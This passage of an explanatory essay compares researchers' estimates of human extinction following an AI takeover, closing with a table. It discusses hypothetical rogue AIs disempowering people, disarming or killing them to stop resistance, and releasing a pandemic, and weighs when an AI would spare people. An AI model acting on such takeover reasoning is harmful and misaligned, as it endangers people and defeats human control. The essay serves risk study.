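Industrial expansion therefore accounts for more than half of Greenblatt's estimated chance of extinction. This result depends heavily on the 85% estimate, which others dispute. One reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Another objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still at least one galaxy, and that an AI could care about people and still prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up that fraction no matter how much the AI could do with it.

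He later became somewhat more pessimistic, and in the comments under Redwood Research's notes he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of all people to perhaps 35%. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough on their own to give up one ten-billionth of their resources, which corresponds to a delay of six months. He gave a 75% chance that trade with other beings would provide enough reason, provided that the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If both conditions held and the two chances were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one reason applied. But he accepted that they were linked, which lowers the combined figure.

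John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, thinks AI will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover, so his 29% isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 25%. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. Assuming AI kills about half of humanity on average in the 1% to 99% range, his figures imply that the chance of a takeover is a little over a third.

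Levin's main objection to Greenblatt is that people would resist rather than let factories boil the oceans. They would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. People would die merely as a side effect only if the AI disarmed them almost at once. It would also have to care enough to do this without killing them, but not enough to avoid causing billions of deaths afterwards. He compares the likely outcomes to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share.

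The objection is strongest for an AI that people can still harm. An AI with secure control of the planet could confine people instead of killing them, and many would then survive in shelters on a ruined Earth. But resistance is a serious problem for long delays. If people knew that the AI meant to use Earth in 50 years, they would have 50 years to prepare, so the AI would have a reason to disarm or kill them at the start.

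The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic about the species. Commenting on Hutchinson's essay in May 2026, he put the chance that humanity survives past 2100 after AIs disempower it at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He reasoned that present civilization uses only about one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources, so a tiny fraction of AIs caring a tiny amount would be enough to keep some people alive. That argument favours having several AIs, provided that the ones that care can protect a shelter from the others, because under a single dominant AI people's survival would depend on what that AI wants.

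An older estimate comes closest to separating the two cases. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level AIs and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that people survive that stage but gradually hand the economy over to many AIs, whose industries then kill them through pollution, shortages or war.

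| Estimate | Futures it covers | What it counts | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt | Those with an AI takeover | Everyone dead within 300 years of it | 25% |
| Levin | All | Extinction, or a tiny fraction left in captivity | 29% |
| MacAskill | Those in which AIs disempower people | The species surviving past 2100 | More than 50%, perhaps 80% or more |
| Critch | All | Everyone dead by about 2050 | 85% |

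Whether a delay counts as survival depends on the deadline. If an AI took over in 2030, left Earth alone for a century and then killed everyone, humanity would have survived by MacAskill's measure but not by Greenblatt's. If the AI waited 301 years, humanity would have survived by both.

Nobody seems to have published separate figures for a single AI and for several. Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would benefit from mass killing, for instance by releasing a pandemic. A reader replied that the power of the leading AI matters more than the number of AIs, since only a very powerful one can safely ignore people. Critch's two figures don't resolve this, because each combines how likely a path is with how deadly it would be, and the first path could involve more than one AI. On the first path, he expects most of the danger to become unavoidable by 2030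 and everyone to be dead before 2040. On the second, he expects most of the danger to become unavoidable in the 2030s and the last people to die in the 2040s. On either path, people would have roughly a decade left once most of the danger was unavoidable.
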